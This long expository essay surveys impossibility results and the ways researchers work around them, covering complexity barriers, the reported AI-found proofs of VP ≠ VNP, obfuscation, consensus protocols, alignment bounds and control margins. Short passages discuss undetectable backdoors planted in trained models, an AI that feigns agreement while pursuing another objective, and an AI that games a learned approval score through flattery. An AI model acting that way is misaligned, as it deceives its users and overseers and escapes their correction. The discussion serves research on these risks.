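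The fast algorithm depends on the circuit's internal structure, so the argument does not relativize or algebrize. The diagonalization at the end keeps it from being a natural proof. Williams's result is far from proving P ≠ NP, because NEXP is a very large class and counting circuits are very restricted. But it was a new theorem about a question on which researchers had been unable to make progress for more than twenty years.

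### The permanent and the determinant

Other researchers moved to an algebraic version of P versus NP, which they hoped would be easier. It concerns two similar polynomials, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant of a 2×2 table of numbers with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad - bc$, and its permanent is $ad + bc$. For a larger $n \times n$ table, both use every product of $n$ entries with one from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest.

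A 20×20 table has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products. Cancellations let us compute the determinant with a few thousand multiplications, but no comparable shortcut is known for the permanent. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant turned this contrast into the conjecture that two classes of polynomial families, VP and VNP, differ. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) describes the conjecture as a version of P ≠ NP for polynomials, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the definitions. An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials, with polynomially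 many variables and polynomial degree, that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains the families that come from adding up a VP polynomial over every 0-or-1 setting of some extra variables. With two extra variables, the sum is $g(x,0,0)+g(x,0,1)+g(x,1,0)+g(x,1,1)$. The number of extra variables can grow polynomially, so the number of terms can grow exponentially. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes VP versus VNP as a question about the power of such a sum, just as P versus NP is about the power of "there exists". The determinant is in VP. The permanent is in VNP, and is as hard as anything in VNP except over fields of characteristic 2, where $1+1=0$ and the permanent equals the determinant.

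Another way to compare the two is to write a permanent as the determinant of a larger table. For a 2×2 table, changing one sign is enough, since the table with rows $(a, -b)$ and $(c, d)$ has determinant $ad + bc$. For a 3×3 table, no change of signs works, and the smallest suitable table is 7×7. For an $n×n$ table, the best general construction uses $2^n - 1$ rows, while the best lower bound proved as of 2025 is about $n^2/2$. When $n = 20$, the construction uses 1,048,575 rows and the lower bound is about 200.

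### Geometric complexity theory

In 2001, Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni published the first paper in a research programme they had planned around this question, which they called geometric complexity theory. The programme uses symmetry to get past the natural proofs barrier. Swapping two rows of a table leaves its permanent unchanged, and multiplying a table by another table of determinant 1 leaves its determinant unchanged. Up to a constant factor, the permanent is the only polynomial of its degree with all its symmetries, and the same is true of the determinant. A random polynomial has hardly any symmetries, so a proof that depends on these symmetries would not apply to most polynomials and would not be natural.

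The programme considers all the polynomials reachable from the determinant of a given size by linear changes of variables, including limits of such polynomials. If the permanent is not among them, it needs a larger determinant. Representation theory, the mathematics of symmetry, breaks the functions on each set of reachable polynomials into standard building blocks. If the permanent were reachable, every block that appears for the permanent would also appear for the determinant. Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped to find a block that appears only for the permanent, which would prove that the permanent is not reachable.

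In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that looking for such blocks could not show that the permanent needs a determinant of more than polynomial size. This was a new barrier for a programme designed to avoid an earlier one. Their result did not rule out proofs that count how many times each block appears, and work on those continued, although the counts are harder to calculate. Mulmuley had always expected that proving P ≠ NP might take a hundred years.

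### The proofs of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP differs from VNP, and OpenAI released another about four hours later. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof and wrote the paper. According to Faisal (2026), *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, the paper is titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field" and is 70 pages long, plus about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version.

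Anthropic proved that a circuit for the $n \times n$ permanent needs size at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, where $\Omega$ allows for a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they grow slowly. Ignoring the constant and taking logarithms to base 2, Anthropic's bound equals $n^{(\log n)^{1/3}}$, which is $n^2$ when $n$ is 256 and does not reach $n^{10}$ until $n$ is $2^{1000}$. OpenAI's reaches $n^{10}$ at $2^{10000}$. The best known circuits have size about $2^n$, so the size actually required is still very uncertain. The same lower bound applies to the number of rows in Valiant's determinant question. In October OpenAI had raised the lower bound on rows from a multiple of $n^2$ to a multiple of $n^3$, which stood as the record for seven weeks and which Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*,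 named one of the month's best results.

According to Aaronson, both proofs seem to begin with a difficult compression step and end with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof adapts a theory Strassen developed for comparing algebraic objects and uses it to split the problem into two cases. An argument about the rank of matrices handles one case and diagonalization handles the other. Aaronson thinks diagonalization lets the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier. He cannot yet explain why an algebraic version of relativization does not block them, and one of his readers asked whether such a version exists.

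Neither paper uses geometric complexity theory. Anthropic's paper contains essentially no algebraic geometry, and Fortnow writes that he cannot say what this means for the programme's future.

The new methods may not transfer to P versus NP. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and questions about them can be much easier. For example, substituting random numbers can test whether an algebraic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial. If the polynomial has degree 100 and the numbers are drawn from a set of a million, a nonzero polynomial gives zero with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The corresponding question for ordinary circuits is whether any input makes the output true, which is NP-complete even for circuits with two layers. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge told New Scientist that the proofs go far beyond earlier techniques, and that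 Varun Kanade of Oxford said P versus NP would still need new ones.

### What to drop and what to try next

The barriers probably saved researchers a lot of work. Without the 1975 theorem, they could have spent decades looking for a cleverer way to list all fast programs and show that each one fails. But nobody records the approaches people did not try, so the work saved is impossible to measure.

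Dropping diagonalization altogether would have been a mistake. The theorem rules out relativizing proofs, and a proof that uses diagonalization relativizes only if all its other steps do too. Williams combined diagonalization with a fast algorithm, and Anthropic and OpenAI combined it with compression. When a barrier rules out a method, researchers can still ask whether the method could supply one step of a proof.

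Geometric complexity theory shows that barriers are a limited guide to what to try instead. Mulmuley and Sohoni had good reason to expect that arguments based on symmetry would avoid the natural proofs barrier, and nobody has shown that they were wrong. But avoiding a barrier is only a necessary condition for success, and very different arguments can do it. After about 25 years of work on the programme, the proofs that succeeded avoided the barrier in another way. A funder in 2001 could have used the barriers to reject proposals, but they were weak evidence for choosing this programme over any other that also avoided them.

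The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programme, which aimed to prove P ≠ NP as well as VP ≠ VNP, and whose methods may still be useful for P ≠ NP. It was also less clear which barriers applied to the algebraic problem. Researchers proposed an algebraic counterpart of natural proofs in 2017, but later evidence was mixed on whether it was a real obstacle. For example, there are efficient tests for polynomials in VP with small coefficients, of the kind that a barrier would have to rule out.

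### Impossibility results and the Unique Games proof

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the unique games conjecture for most of her career, read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release. She complained that it cited earlier work "without discussing why it can be used despite impossibility results". Her texts, which Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse*, do not specify which results she meant. The proof encodes information in a new way that she found bizarre, which may be why the impossibility results don't apply to it.

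One well-known limit on such proofs comes from a subexponential algorithm for unique games that Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found in 2010. Anyone who could rewrite 3-SAT as a unique game of about the same size could use their algorithm to solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. If the exponential time hypothesis were true, a proof of the unique games conjecture that starts from 3-SAT would therefore have to make the problem much larger. An algorithm for 3-SAT has since refuted the hypothesis. The conclusion is still plausible, because a rewriting of similar size would give a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT than that one, but it no longer follows from the original argument.

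Before computers could check proofs, an unexplained conflict with an impossibility result was a good reason to stop reading. The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, so a reader can instead take the conflict as a sign that some condition of the earlier result does not hold, and look for that condition. The paper is little help in finding it. Moshkovitz had to ask an AI model to assemble the basic claims about one component from scattered statements, and Gasarch reports that Fortnow got a more readable version by asking Claude to rewrite the paper.

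## Changing the problem after an impossibility proof

A researcher can try to change any condition in an impossibility proof. Wantzel proved that a straightedge and compass cannot trisect every angle, but someone who still needs to trisect angles can accept an approximation. A third is the sum 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, and a straightedge and compass can cut any angle into quarters, sixteenths and so on. Ten terms of the sum trisect a 60° angle with an error of about 0.00002°, which is accurate enough for carpentry. Exact trisection is possible if the problem is restricted to right angles or if the straightedge can be marked. The goal can change too, so someone who wants to share a round cake among three people can weigh the portions on a kitchen scale instead of trisecting an angle.

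Another common change is to allow randomness, which often helps against an opponent, though not with trisection. An opponent who knows a fixed rule can prepare a case that defeats it, but can't predict the coin flips in a randomized one.

Whether a change to the problem is worth making depends on why someone wanted to trisect an angle, which cannot be learned from the proof. A carpenter and a geometer will choose different changes.

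### Hiding how a program works

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that sets prices but keep the pricing rule secret. It needs an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. The ideal is virtual black-box obfuscation, where an efficient observer can learn nothing from the code that they couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of their choice.

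Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program, and published the full version in 2012 as *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. They construct a program $P$ that reveals a secret to anyone who has its code. $P$ contains two random 100-bit strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a secret bit $b$. On input $\alpha$, $P$ outputs $\beta$. If the input is the text of a program $Q$, $P$ runs $Q$ on $\alpha$ for a limited time and outputs $b$ if the result is $\beta$. In all other cases $P$ outputs 0.

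An observer who can only run $P$ will almost certainly never learn $b$. They would have to guess $\alpha$ or submit a program that happens to output $\beta$, and each attempt has about a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance of working. But an observer who has the code, however scrambled, can give $P$ its own code as input. The scrambled code still outputs $\beta$ on input $\alpha$, so $P$ outputs $b$.

A circuit has a fixed input size, usually too small to hold the circuit's own description. Lecture notes titled *Program Obfuscation* solve this problem with homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data. The circuit supplies an encryption of $\alpha$, and the observer runs the circuit's code on it to get an encryption of $\beta$. The circuit outputs $b$ when it receives the encryption of $\beta$.

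Nobody would want to sell $P$, so an obvious response is to try to obfuscate only some kinds of program. Ran Canetti and Hoeteck Wee showed, under various complexity assumptions, how to obfuscate programs that accept one input and reject all others, as a password check does. But Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argue that this success is unlikely to extend to most programs of interest if the observer also has other information, as real attackers usually do.

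The company could instead run the program on its own server and let customers send their inputs. Customers would have exactly the access that the ideal allows, but the program would no longer work offline and the company would see their data. Putting the program on a tamper-resistant chip avoids both problems, but the program stays hidden only as long as nobody opens the chip.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

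Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker notion in the same paper. As defined in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020), it requires that when two circuits of the same size produce the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which one was obfuscated. The proof about $P$ doesn't apply because this definition doesn't require hiding $b$, which every program that behaves like $P$ reveals when it runs on its own code.

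At first the notion looked almost useless, because its guarantee concerns pairs of programs and the company has only one. An obfuscator with unlimited time could meet the definition by always outputting the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Equivalent circuits would become identical, so nobody could tell them apart, but that first circuit might reveal the pricing rule.

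Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum noticed in 2007 that indistinguishability obfuscation is nevertheless the best that any obfuscator can do. Suppose some rewriting of a program hides its secret. If the original program is padded to the same length as the rewritten one, obfuscating either gives indistinguishable results. The obfuscated rewritten program reveals no more than the rewritten program itself, so the obfuscated original hides the secret too, even if nobody knows the rewriting.

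Cryptographers then learned to design programs for which a suitable rewriting exists. Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random 100-bit string into 200 bits that look random. Alice picks a secret string $s$ and publishes $y = G(s)$. To send her a bit $m$, Bob obfuscates a program that outputs $m$ if its input $x$ satisfies $G(x) = y$, and 0 otherwise. Alice runs the obfuscated program on $s$ to get $m$.

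To see why an eavesdropper can't learn $m$, suppose $y$ is truly random. $G$ has at most $2^{100}$ outputs among the $2^{200}$ possible strings, so almost certainly no $x$ satisfies $G(x) = y$. The program then outputs 0 on every input whatever $m$ is, so the obfuscated versions for $m = 0$ and $m = 1$ are indistinguishable. Since the eavesdropper can't tell the real $y$ from a random one, they can't learn $m$ with the real $y$ either.

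This is public-key encryption, which nobody knows how to build from $G$ alone. By 2020, more than a hundred papers had used indistinguishability obfuscation, according to Jain and colleagues. ARC's worry that training could scramble a network beyond analysis needs only this weaker notion, because a network with a hidden trigger of the form $G(x) = y$ could look just like a network with no trigger. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for every program.

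### From the 2013 candidate to the 2020 construction

Sanjam Garg and five colleagues published the first candidate construction of indistinguishability obfuscation for all circuits in 2013. An obfuscated program has to add and multiply hidden numbers and reveal only the final result. The candidate used multilinear maps, which encode numbers with some noise, allow long chains of multiplications, and let anyone test whether the final result is zero. Attackers found that each successful test gave them an equation involving the noise, and with enough of these they could solve for the secrets.

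Researchers repaired the maps, and attackers broke many of the repairs. Jain and colleagues cite a dozen papers describing attacks and point out that every earlier construction had needed assumptions invented for the purpose. The attacks were not evidence of a general impossibility, because each refuted only the assumption behind a particular scheme.

Meanwhile, other researchers reduced the number of multiplications required. Eventually they only needed to multiply two secret numbers at a time, which cryptographers could already do with pairings, a well-studied tool built from elliptic curves. They still lacked a pseudorandom generator that needs only products of two secret numbers.

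Jain and colleagues start with an ordinary generator in which each output bit depends on a few bits of the seed $\sigma$, and its formula may multiply more than two of those bits. They publish the seed in masked form as $b = sA + e + \sigma$, where $A$ is a public random table, $s$ is a short secret vector, and $e$ is noise that is zero in most places. Wherever $e$ is zero, $b - sA$ equals $\sigma$, so substituting it into the formula gives the correct output. Because $s$ is short, they can calculate products of its entries in advance and store them, which leaves only products of two stored numbers. The noise makes a few outputs wrong, but the corrections are also short enough to store.

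The security proof depends on four hardness assumptions:

| Assumption | What no efficient attacker can do |
|---|---|
| SXDH, for groups linked by a pairing | Given $g^x$ and $g^y$ in either group, tell $g^{xy}$ from a random element |
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Tell $sA + e$ from random numbers when all the entries of $e$ are small |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large fields | Tell $sA + e$ from random numbers when most entries of $e$ are zero and the rest are random |
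| Local pseudorandom generators | Tell the output from random bits, although each bit depends on only a few bits of the seed |

Cryptographers had studied all four assumptions for other purposes. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Schneier (2020) called the construction "a pretty amazing theoretical result" based on assumptions that make real-world sense. The construction is still far too slow for ordinary software.

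### Whether the four assumptions still hold

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026), which protects US government communications, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but it named no algorithm. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, quoted by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, it said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They are withholding the methods.

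SXDH is the assumption most in doubt. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA has issued guidance telling operators to flag most elliptic curves and all pairing-based cryptography. This alone is weak evidence, because Matishak and Martin note that none of the listed methods were approved for national security systems. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the list as a sign that 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the 384-bit curve is fine as a stopgap. On 8 December, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography.

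Such a weakness could break real systems without refuting SXDH. The best published attack on a well-chosen $\lambda$-bit curve takes about $2^{\lambda/2}$ steps. If a new attack took $2^{\lambda/4}$ steps, a government could break a 256-bit curve in $2^{64}$ steps, while a 384-bit curve would still take $2^{96}$. This would still satisfy the 2020 proof, which requires only that, for some fixed $c > 0$, no attack succeeds within $2^{\lambda^c}$ steps. A polynomial-time attack on all pairings would refute the assumption. A large quantum computer could run one, so nobody expected the construction to be secure against quantum computers.

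LWE looks safer. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate attack, found with AI, on certain structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions, with extra symmetry). Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that the attack would need astronomical quantum resources and does not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. The 2020 construction is unstructured because its table $A$ is completely random. Goldwasser has an interest in reassuring people, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But Anthropic and OpenAI also write that their undisclosed findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which include lattice methods.

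Nobody has publicly reported a comparable attack on LPN or on local generators. The algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis can search for a generator's seed, because each output bit gives a rule with only a few variables. But it is too slow to refute the assumption or to threaten the pseudorandom functions behind the natural proofs barrier.

Three of the four assumptions therefore appear intact, and only the companies and the government know how seriously the fourth is threatened. A later construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai doesn't need LWE, but it still needs pairings. If the pairing assumption failed completely, the 2020 theorem would still be true, but one of its premises would be false. Indistinguishability obfuscation would again be an open problem, with no proof that it is impossible.

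### Agreement among unreliable computers

Banks keep copies of their records on several computers, which have to agree on whether a payment went through. In the simplest version of this problem, each computer starts with 0 or 1, and they must all choose the same value. Both outcomes must be possible, which rules out always choosing 0. Every computer that keeps running must eventually decide. Messages always arrive, but may take any length of time.

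Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if messages can be delayed without limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group of computers will reach agreement when even one of them might crash. The basic difficulty is that the other computers can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

A situation is undecided if either outcome is still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive. The proof first shows that some starting situation is undecided. One set of starting values can lead to 0 and another can lead to 1, and the first can be changed into the second one computer at a time. If no situation along the way were undecided, two neighbouring ones would lead to opposite outcomes while differing in only one computer's value. If that computer crashed immediately, the others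 would have the same information in both situations and would have to make the same decision, which is a contradiction.

An opponent who controls the order of delivery can then keep the situation undecided forever. If delivering some waiting message $m$ would settle the outcome no matter which messages arrived before it, then there is some situation in which delivering $m$ now leads to one outcome, and delivering another message $m'$ first and then $m$ leads to the other. If $m$ and $m'$ go to different computers, their order cannot change the outcome. If they go to the same computer, suppose that computer stops responding. The others must decide without it, since it may have crashed. But it might only be slow, and when it resumes, either order of delivery is still possible, so their decision would contradict the outcome of one of those orders.

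So the opponent can always find a time to deliver $m$ that leaves the outcome open. By repeating this with the oldest waiting message each time, the opponent creates an endless run in which every message arrives and no computer crashes, but no computer ever decides.

### Three ways around the 1985 proof

Randomness keeps the opponent from planning ahead. In a protocol that Michael Ben-Or published in 1983, computers exchange values in rounds, and a computer that sees no clear majority flips a coin to choose its next value. Eventually enough coins match, so the computers decide with probability 1, and they never decide on different values. However, there is no fixed limit on how long this takes. If ten computers all flip, the chance that every coin matches is 1 in 512. A shared coin is much faster, but the computers then need a way to produce one that the opponent can't predict.

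In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer added the assumption that messages can be arbitrarily late for a while, but after some unknown moment all arrive within a fixed time. Protocols designed for this setting never let two computers disagree, however unreliable the network is. The computers reach a decision once the network settles down, if more than half of them are running, but they may decide nothing during a long outage. Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol, which many databases use, has the same tradeoff.

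Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg proposed failure detectors, which give each computer a list of others that may have crashed. The list can contain mistakes. With Vassos Hadzilacos, they proved that when a majority of computers work, agreement is possible if all working computers eventually settle on one working computer to trust, and that no less information is enough. No program can provide even this in the 1985 setting, because it would contradict the theorem. In practice, engineers suspect a computer that takes too long to reply, so the detector still depends on an assumption about timing. Keeping that assumption inside the detector lets them prove the rest of the protocol correct without knowing how the network behaves.

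A bank can accept these compromises, because a payment that stalls for a few seconds does much less harm than two copies of an account with different balances. A flight-control computer that must act within 20 milliseconds cannot wait for network delays to subside, so its designers need hardware that guarantees delivery times. Computers that average temperature readings, unlike those that process payments, can accept approximate agreement, which they can reach to within any chosen margin without randomness or timing assumptions.

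### Agreement about what an AI should value

Aran Nayebi also treats AI alignment as an agreement problem, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025). In Nayebi's model, $N$ agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages until their estimates for each of $M$ objectives are within $\varepsilon$ of one another, with high probability. In the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

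$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable.

The bound is less alarming for small groups. Ignoring the constant, a hundred participants who want to agree on a thousand objectives to within 1% need about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. With eight billion participants, agreeing on a single objective takes about 50 million terabytes. The bound is this large because everyone must agree about everything, so Nayebi suggests dropping that requirement and choosing a smaller set of objectives by consensus.

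Nayebi also proves that a limited sample of tests will miss some rare, harmful situations when the range of situations is very large, and therefore recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical situations instead of spreading it evenly. This helps if people can tell in advance which situations are safety-critical.

A shorter list of objectives also serves the original purpose only if people can fix what it leaves out. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes a list that puts deference to people and a working off switch ahead of the AI's task. This requires much less of an AI than learning everyone's values, but it leaves open who should control the switch. The agreement model also assumes that agents communicate honestly, so it does not cover an AI that agrees with everyone about an objective and then pursues another.

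### Removing a flaw without finding it

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a flaw in it that no efficient test will detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues responded by looking instead for a way to get correct answers from a model whether or not it has such a flaw.

In the simplest case, the right answers follow a linear rule $f$, with arithmetic modulo a prime number. Then $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for every $r$. Suppose the model is right on 99% of inputs, and an attacker chose the other 1%. To find $f(x)$, the user picks $r$ at random, runs the model on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtracts. Each of these two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any input, so the attacker cannot choose errors that target $x$. The difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the user repeats this with 15 different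 values of $r$ and takes the most common answer, the chance that most of the results are wrong is less than one in a billion.

The method gives users correct answers without revealing whether there was a flaw, so it doesn't help a buyer who wants evidence that the supplier cheated. Using it also requires knowing what kind of rule the correct answers follow. Goldwasser's group handles functions close to linear ones, polynomials and some others with a simple structure, but nobody knows a comparable rule for conversation or programming, so the method cannot yet clean up a language model.

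### When the new problem helps nobody

The company with the secret pricing rule gained little from the research on obfuscation. The weaker definition doesn't guarantee that the rule stays hidden, and the 2020 construction would be too slow even if it did. The work was worthwhile because it gave cryptographers a powerful tool for other purposes, but anyone who had funded it to protect pricing software would have been disappointed.

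It is worse when a problem changes several times and nobody needs the final version. Someone might start by trying to make an AI do what its users intend. Intentions are hard to measure, so they try to make it give answers that users approve of. Asking users is slow, so they train a second model to predict approval, and then work on raising the predicted score. Each change looks small, but an AI could now get an excellent score by flattering people or by exploiting mistakes in the second model.

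A researcher who compares each version of a problem only with the previous one can easily miss how many of the original uses have been lost. If each of five changes preserves 80% of the previous version's uses, the last version preserves only about a third of the original ones. To guard against this, she can write down, before the first change, who needs a solution and what they would do with it. After each change, she can ask whether those people could use a solution to the new problem. If they couldn't, she needs to find someone else who could, or return to the previous version.

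## Replacing a yes-or-no question with a measured limit

No controller can keep an aircraft stable whatever happens to it. Control engineers therefore ask how wrong their model of the aircraft can be before the controller fails, which they call a margin, and what they would have to give up to tolerate a larger error. The gain margin is the factor by which the aircraft can respond more strongly or more weakly than the model predicts before it becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag it can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. At 10 radians per second, a phase margin of 45° allows a delay of 0.08 seconds. According to Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, flight control requirements typically specify a phase margin of 45° and a gain margin of a factor of two in either direction.

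### Doyle's counterexample

By the 1970s, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method was the leading way to design a controller. The designer describes the system with linear equations and random noise, and chooses a penalty that adds up squared errors and squared commands. Standard formulas then give the controller with the lowest average penalty. In this controller, a filter estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator computes a command from that estimate. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström say the method is popular partly because it is automatic, handles many inputs and outputs, and shows the designer the best performance possible.

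A regulator with access to the true state remains stable even if the system's response falls to half its expected strength or rises without limit, and its phase margin is at least 60°. Engineers did not know whether any such guarantee held when the regulator had to rely on the filter's estimate of the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there are no guaranteed margins in that case.

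His example has two state variables:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $u$ is the command, $y$ is the measurement, and $w$ and $v$ are noise with intensities $\sigma$ and 1. The goal is to minimize the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The best regulator multiplies the sum of the estimates of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $-f$, where $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$. The best filter corrects both estimates by $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$ times the error in its predicted measurement.

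Now suppose the command has $m$ times its expected effect, perhaps because a motor is slightly stronger than its data sheet says. The system is stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive, and the constant term of that polynomial is

$$1 + (1-m)df.$$

This is negative once $m$ exceeds $1 + 1/(df)$. With $q = \sigma = 1$, the system becomes unstable if the command is 5.6% too strong or 8% too weak. With $q = \sigma = 10{,}000$, a command 0.01% too strong is enough. Since $df$ can be as large as we like, LQG control guarantees no margin. Doyle added that engineers had often raised $q$ and $\sigma$ hoping to make their controllers less sensitive to errors.

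The theorem that LQG control has the lowest average cost is still true, but it assumes that the model is exact, as does Nussbaum's proof about steering in an unknown direction.

Doyle suggested giving up some of the filter's accuracy by designing it for noise that does not exist. In his example with $q=1$, the designer assumes noise that enters together with the command. If the assumed intensity is 1, the command can be 8% too strong before the system becomes unstable. At an intensity of a million, the command can be six times too strong, but the filter reacts much more to errors in the measurement. Course slides from UC Berkeley (2016) trace the resulting method, loop transfer recovery, to this note and a 1979 paper by Doyle and Gunter Stein.

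In the 1980s, researchers in what became robust control included the model's possible errors in the problem statement. The designer describes a set of systems that might be the real one and looks for one controller that stabilizes all of them. The question is then how large the set can be while such a controller still exists.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

Some limits hold for every controller, however clever the designer. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found the best known of these in the 1940s. It concerns the sensitivity $S = 1/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the combined response of the system and its controller around the feedback loop. At frequency $\omega$, feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by $|S(j\omega)|$. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. If the closed loop is stable and $L$ falls off fast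 enough at high frequencies, then

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i).$$

The numbers $p_i$ are the unstable poles. If a system has a real unstable pole $p$, its distance from the target grows like $e^{pt}$ without control. For a complex pole, the real part gives the growth rate.

If there are no unstable poles, the right side is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the negative and positive areas must be equal. Halving disturbances over a band 10 radians per second wide contributes about −6.9 to the integral. The controller must then amplify disturbances at other frequencies, for example by doubling them over another band of the same width. The amplification comes from delay. By the time a controller responds to a fast disturbance, the disturbance may have reversed, and the correction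 then adds to it. If the system has unstable poles, amplification must exceed suppression by $\pi\sum\mathrm{Re}(p_i)$.

Stein (2003), in a published version of his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, calls the logarithm of the sensitivity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. According to Stein, spreading the dirt in a layer too thin to matter over an infinite range of frequencies would require the loop to respond very precisely at all of them, which no hardware does. Every real loop has an available bandwidth $\Omega_a$, the frequency beyond which its response is too uncertain to shape, and nearly all the dirt has to fit below it.

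The same limit applies to a person balancing a stick on one hand. If all its mass is at the top, a stick of length $\ell$ has an unstable pole at $p = \sqrt{g/\ell}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth, $\Omega_a$, at 10 to 15 radians per second. Keeping the sensitivity constant over that range gives the lowest possible peak, $e^{\pi p/\Omega_a}$. At 12 radians per second, the peak is 2.3 for a one-meter stick, 4.5 for a 30-centimeter stick and 13 for a 10-centimeter stick. At such high sensitivities, small imperfections in the person's movements are enough to make the stick fall.

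### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, built to be unstable so that it would be more efficient at supersonic speeds. Below the speed of sound it was much more unstable, with a pole as high as 6 radians per second. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick about a foot long.

Stein assumed an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second and good control up to $\Omega_1 = 3$. He let the sensitivity rise in proportion to frequency until it reached its peak $M$ at $\Omega_1$, stay at $M$ until $\Omega_a$, and equal 1 beyond that. Bode's integral then gives

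$$\Omega_1(\ln M - 1) + (\Omega_a - \Omega_1)\ln M = \pi p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = e^{(\pi p + \Omega_1)/\Omega_a} \approx 1.73.$$

A peak of $M$ guarantees a phase margin of at least $2\arcsin(1/2M)$, which here is 34°. Guaranteeing 45° requires a peak of at most 1.31, which the designers could have reached by doubling the available bandwidth to 82 radians per second or by reducing the pole from 6 to about 2.5. Giving up good control at low frequencies would not have been enough, because $M$ is still 1.6 when $\Omega_1$ is zero.

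Several design teams looked for a controller that met the specification, but none ever found one, and they argued about why. The X-29 flew 374 test flights under a relaxed specification.

Grauer, a NASA engineer, rechecked this calculation in 2025 and found the figure of 40 radians per second reasonable. Stein had attributed it to the bending of the fuselage and the speed of the computer, but it came mainly from the actuators that move the control surfaces, together with a part of the control law that compensated for their lag. Without that compensation, the available bandwidth would have been about 25 radians per second. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, although Stein had treated it as a property of the hardware.

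The real aircraft was also less robust than the formula suggests. At one flight condition with a pole of 5.1, the formula gives a peak of 1.6, but a detailed model has a peak of 2.7. For NASA's newer X-59, the formula again underestimated the peak, although the gain and phase margins calculated directly from detailed models were acceptable. Bode's integral is exact, but engineers estimate the bandwidth they put into it. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

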